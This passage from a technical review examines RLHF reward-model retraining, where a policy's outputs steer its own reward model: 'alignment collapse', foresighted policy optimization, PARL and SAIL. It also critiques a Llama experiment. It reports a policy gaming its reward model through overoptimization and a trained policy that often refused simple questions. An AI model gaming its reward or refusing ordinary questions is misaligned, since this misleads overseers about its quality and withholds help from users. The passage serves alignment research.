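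None of this requires intent from the policy. In the linear experiment, the policy is just a list of 50 numbers, and collapse occurs because training leaves out the policy's influence on the reward model, not because the policy exploits that influence. *Alignment Tampering* describes another way a policy can steer its reward model without being aware of training. If the policy's better answers happen to share a bias, raters who choose them for quality also teach the reward model to favor the bias.

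### Foresighted policy optimization

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term back with an adjustable weight κ. Computing it exactly requires inverting H, which for a reward model with 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. FPO therefore replaces H with the identity matrix and ḡ with the score gradient of the response itself. This simplification comes from TracIn, a method for tracing a model's predictions to its training examples. With squared error, the corrected reward is

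r − κ · (r − u) · ‖∇r‖²

where u is the true reward and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to φ. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. It takes only one extra gradient per response, but it requires knowing u. If κ‖∇r‖² equals 1, the corrected reward is u itself.

The linear experiment comes close to this. It used κ = 0.1, and ‖∇r‖² is 12 at the target, so the corrected reward there is 1.2u − 0.2r, where u is the true reward. FPO got near the target, but a policy trained mostly on the true reward should do that anyway.

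In a second experiment, responses had 10 dimensions and the reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each of 4,000 rounds took 15 policy steps, added five newly labeled responses, and updated the reward model on the latest 50. Ordinary retraining at first approached the best response and then drifted away, while FPO converged to it. The pattern held across five random seeds. But FPO again had access to the true reward, so these experiments are better evidence that ordinary retraining can fail than that FPO fixes the problem.

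The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. This assumption failed in the network experiment, where H had a negative eigenvalue at all 81 checkpoints examined. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with H⁻¹ (average cosine similarity 0.96), but without convexity, H⁻¹ no longer reliably describes how a refit would respond.

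For practical use, Gauthier and colleagues propose a lookahead version that estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update reduced a response's score lead over a reference response, the method treats the response as overrated. This approach needs no extra labels, but it can only detect errors that recent labels have begun to correct, because an error that no label has addressed leaves the scores unchanged.

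### The Llama experiment

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight responses of at most 32 tokens to one prompt. Standard training selected the response with the highest score, and FPO selected the one with the highest corrected score. The policy then trained to make the selected response more likely, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that response and one from a frozen copy of the original Llama model. The reward model's training changed only its output layer.

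Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the final policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs. standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

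The largest gain comes from an unequal comparison. FPO with true preferences used 4,000 judgments from the simulated rater, covering all eight candidates, while standard training used 500. A fair baseline would have given standard training the additional labels too.

The simulated rater is a further problem because it was the frozen Llama model, and it preferred whichever response that model assigned a higher probability per token. The policy started from the same model, so correcting the reward toward this rater favors responses typical of the untrained policy, much as a stronger KL penalty would. The published examples fit this explanation. FPO with true preferences often declined to answer, even when asked to name the United Arab Emirates from a description, and the judge was instructed to penalize confident false statements. Gauthier and colleagues did not compare any of the policies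 with the untrained model, so it is unclear whether standard training made the answers worse or FPO made them better.

Lookahead FPO had no such access to the rater when it selected responses. For 93% of candidates, it correctly estimated whether the reward model was overconfident, and its estimates changed the selection in 45% of steps. But Lookahead FPO's advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, and the test does not account for variation between runs.

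The extra computation is modest when only the output layer changes. The experiment took about 10 hours on a laptop, plus remote calls to the judge. If all the reward model's weights were trained, an additional gradient for every candidate would require far more computation.

### When the reward model moves first

The earlier *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order of the game by formulating RLHF as a bilevel problem, in which one optimization contains another. The outer problem chooses the reward model φ that best predicts human choices. The inner problem trains the optimal policy for φ, and humans compare that policy's outputs. The outer loss is thus the reward model's performative risk. The solution to PARL's problem is a performatively optimal reward model, whereas ordinary retraining aims for a performatively stable one. In the game of Gauthier and colleagues,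 the solution is a performatively optimal policy, the one that scores highest after the reward model is refit.

PARL adds a term to the usual refitting gradient to account for how φ changes the policy's behavior. The added term again involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives, now of the policy's objective. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

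*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) avoids the inverse for language models. As in DPO, the policy supplies the scores, which turns the two problems into one. The gradient is then DPO's gradient on the policy's own responses, plus a term that changes which responses the policy gives. With Llama-3 8B, the version in which the policy wrote and labeled some of its own responses won 50.4% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, against 39.1% for DPO. On a smaller model, that version took 86% more training time than DPO. DPO used only the fixed dataset, so the gain could come from the new responses rather than the extra term.

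It isn't clear that a developer should want this optimum. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad response, equally likely under π₀, and the good one's true reward is 3 points higher. Suppose also that β is 1 and the policy generates both responses in each pair.

| Reward model | Predicted lead | Good responses after training | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 3.0 | 95% | 0.65 |
| Performatively optimal | 1.2 | 76% | 0.56 |

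The stable reward model is correct, but its policy produces mostly pairs of identical good responses, and the loss on each such pair is log 2, or 0.69. The performatively optimal model understates the lead of good responses over bad ones, which keeps more bad responses in the data and makes the comparisons easier to predict. Ding and colleagues note that their extra term favors diverse pairs and see this as useful exploration. It may be useful during data collection, but here it makes the final policy worse. Their experiments limited the effect by giving the extra term a small weight.

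*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) proves convergence for a regularized version of this objective, and *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the objective to the worst case over imperfect preference labels.

### Why retraining helped in other experiments

Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimization decreased over four rounds of retraining, which seems to contradict alignment collapse. The Llama experiment doesn't really conflict with their finding, because it compared only final policies and did not show that standard training got worse over time. The collapse appears in the two small simulations, whose setup differed from Wolf and colleagues' in several ways.

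| | Wolf and colleagues, best version | Gauthier and colleagues, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Preferences of a 7-billion-parameter gold model | Exact true reward |
| Responses labeled | Pairs from the latest policy | Single responses from the latest policy |
| Old data | All kept | Latest 50 responses |
| Reward model | Retrained from the same starting point | Updated from the previous round |
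| Policy | Restarted from the reference | Continued from the previous round |

Label quality can't explain the collapse, since exact rewards are better labels than a gold model's preferences. The choice of pairs is also an unlikely cause, because scoring responses individually reveals even the errors that both responses in a pair share, which cancel when the two are compared.

Ordinary retraining approached the best response when Gauthier and colleagues kept the full history of data and let the policy continue as before. Enlarging the memory from 1 to 500 responses did not consistently help. With the full history, the reward model is still trained on data from regions that the policy has left, so correcting one error is less likely to bring back an older one. Giving the network 256 units per layer instead of 32 also largely removed the collapse, even with the short memory. A larger network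 can fit the true reward in several regions at once.

Restarting the policy seems to offer separate protection. Wolf and colleagues saw gains from using only the latest comparisons when they restarted the policy, but they saw no recovery from overoptimization when they continued the existing policy and limited the data. The second setup is similar to the one in which the small simulations collapsed.

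The results are therefore compatible. In the loops that failed, the policy was never restarted and the reward model had limited memory and, in the simulations, limited capacity too. Keeping all the data prevented the failure in the small network, but it is less certain to do so in a language model. The small network's true reward had a single peak in 10 dimensions, and its 4,000 rounds supplied 20,000 exact labels. A language model has far more ways to leave the region that its past comparisons cover.
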